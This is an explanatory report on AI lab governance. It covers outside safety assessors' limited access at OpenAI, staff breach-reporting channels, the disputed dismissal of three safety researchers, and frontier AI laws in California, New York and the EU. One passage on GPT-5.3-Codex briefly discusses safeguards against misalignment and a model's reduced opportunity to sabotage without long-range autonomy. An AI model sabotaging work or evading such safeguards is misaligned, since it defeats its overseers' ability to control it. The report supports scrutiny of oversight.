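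This last rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published as fact. It also makes employees' accounts harder to use when they are most needed, which is when no document proves the same thing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance, so a worried engineer could hardly raise a concern with Apollo in confidence.

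OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting with limited access may be a sensible way to test security and working methods. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details. Once they do, it will be easier to judge whether OpenAI is working towards Altman's promise or retreating from it.

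The published terms don't require OpenAI to wait for any assessor before launching a model, but they may require the assessor to give OpenAI time before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessments include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, since an attacker could use an unfixed one. It is harder to justify when the finding is that the company should not have released the model at all, because users then need the warning before the company has finished the repair.

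### How staff can report a breach

Employees often see a problem months before outsiders do. At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they prefer. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board on reports every quarter. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

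In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded version of the procedure, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This helps in the common case where someone isn't sure what the rule means. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. But a report starts an investigation without pausing the launch, so a model could launch before the investigation ends. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring the board to decide whether a launch may proceed whenever a credible report about it is unresolved.

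OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets any employee report a possible breach through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct confirmed breaches.

Reporting channels work only if people dare to use them. Suppose three employees know about a flaw in a safety test, and each would independently report it with probability 0.5. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If fear of losing their jobs lowers each probability to 0.1, the chance falls to about 27%, even if the written procedure is the same.

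### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI told reporters that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures.

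Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their side in a letter on 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information about Astra to the press and believed they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies during it, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

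Korbak said separately that OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

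OpenAI disputed this version. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found breaches of clear policies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published the evidence.

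Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have believed he was doing his job, while managers believed he had shared something he should not have. To tell whether the company punished a breach or used one as a pretext, outsiders would need to know the written rules for sharing information with METR at the time, what he shared, and whether OpenAI treated similar conduct by other employees the same way. If the policies were changing during the investigation, "clear" seems a strong word for them, at least as they applied to METR.

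Whoever is right, other employees who work with outside evaluators now have reason to wonder which conversations might get them dismissed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also help the company, since it could then discipline staff for a genuine breach without seeming to punish them for speaking openly.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or limit its access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the assessors it announced in November, but the access was narrower than Altman had promised. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed. Their letter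 could attract attention but could not compel OpenAI to meet these requests.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies most fully to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, how they review those risks and their safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how their internal governance ensures that staff carry this out. The law doesn't specify who must sign off, how much risk is acceptable or what evidence is enough. Companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

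The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's.

The European Union addresses the decision more directly. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories must define in advance what makes a risk acceptable, allow a margin of safety, and continue developing or releasing a model only if its risks meet that standard. They must also assign responsibility for managing and overseeing the risks, and normally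 bring in independent evaluators. But each company writes its own standard and judges whether its model meets it.

| Rules | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, which the code helps companies to follow | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

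The American penalties are small compared with the value of a launch. If a month's delay would cost a company $100 million, a $1 million fine gives it little financial reason to wait, even if the fine is certain. A company with annual sales of $40 billion could face a European fine of $1.2 billion. A 10% chance of paying that is an expected loss of $120 million, which would be more than the cost of the delay. Publicity and lawsuits could raise the cost of a breach under any of these laws.

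Signatories to the European code send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market, so officials see the company's reasoning at about the same time as the first users get the model. The company doesn't need their approval to release it. If the European Commission later finds a serious problem, it can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is the only power in the three laws that resembles a regulator's veto, and an order would come too late for a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

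California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office can therefore learn about a danger before the public does, but the law doesn't authorise it to block a release.

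SB 53 also protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Reports to outside evaluators or journalists aren't covered, so an employee who took a concern to METR could not count on this protection. That makes a company's own rules on talking to evaluators more important.

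### Who decides what a company's rule means

California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, which makes their own promises legally binding. The first public dispute over this requirement began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required before large-scale internal use of such a model. If that is correct, OpenAI violated SB 53 as well as its own framework.

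OpenAI answered that it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for long periods without help. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and promised to clarify the wording. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the rule did not look ambiguous to him.

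OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable as a safety principle, because a model that can't pursue a plan for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But it fits the published text less well, since the requirement for High cybersecurity models didn't mention autonomy as a condition. Under this interpretation, the safeguards were unnecessary if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for that, so it relied on its own indirect, uncertain evidence to show that the model met the condition it had added.

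Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The Midas Project could complain but could not ask a judge to settle what the framework meant. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. Unless the office sues, OpenAI's reading stands in practice, because the company has already released the model based on it. Even if a court rejected that reading, people would have been using the model for months or years by then.

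SB 53 also lets a company wait up to 30 days after a material change to publish its modified framework and its reasons, so the public might learn of a weaker standard only after the release that relied on it. If a company thinks a rule is ambiguous, it could instead publish its interpretation before the launch and have someone outside management, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, approve it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to explain the autonomy condition before anyone knew whether the model needed the exception.
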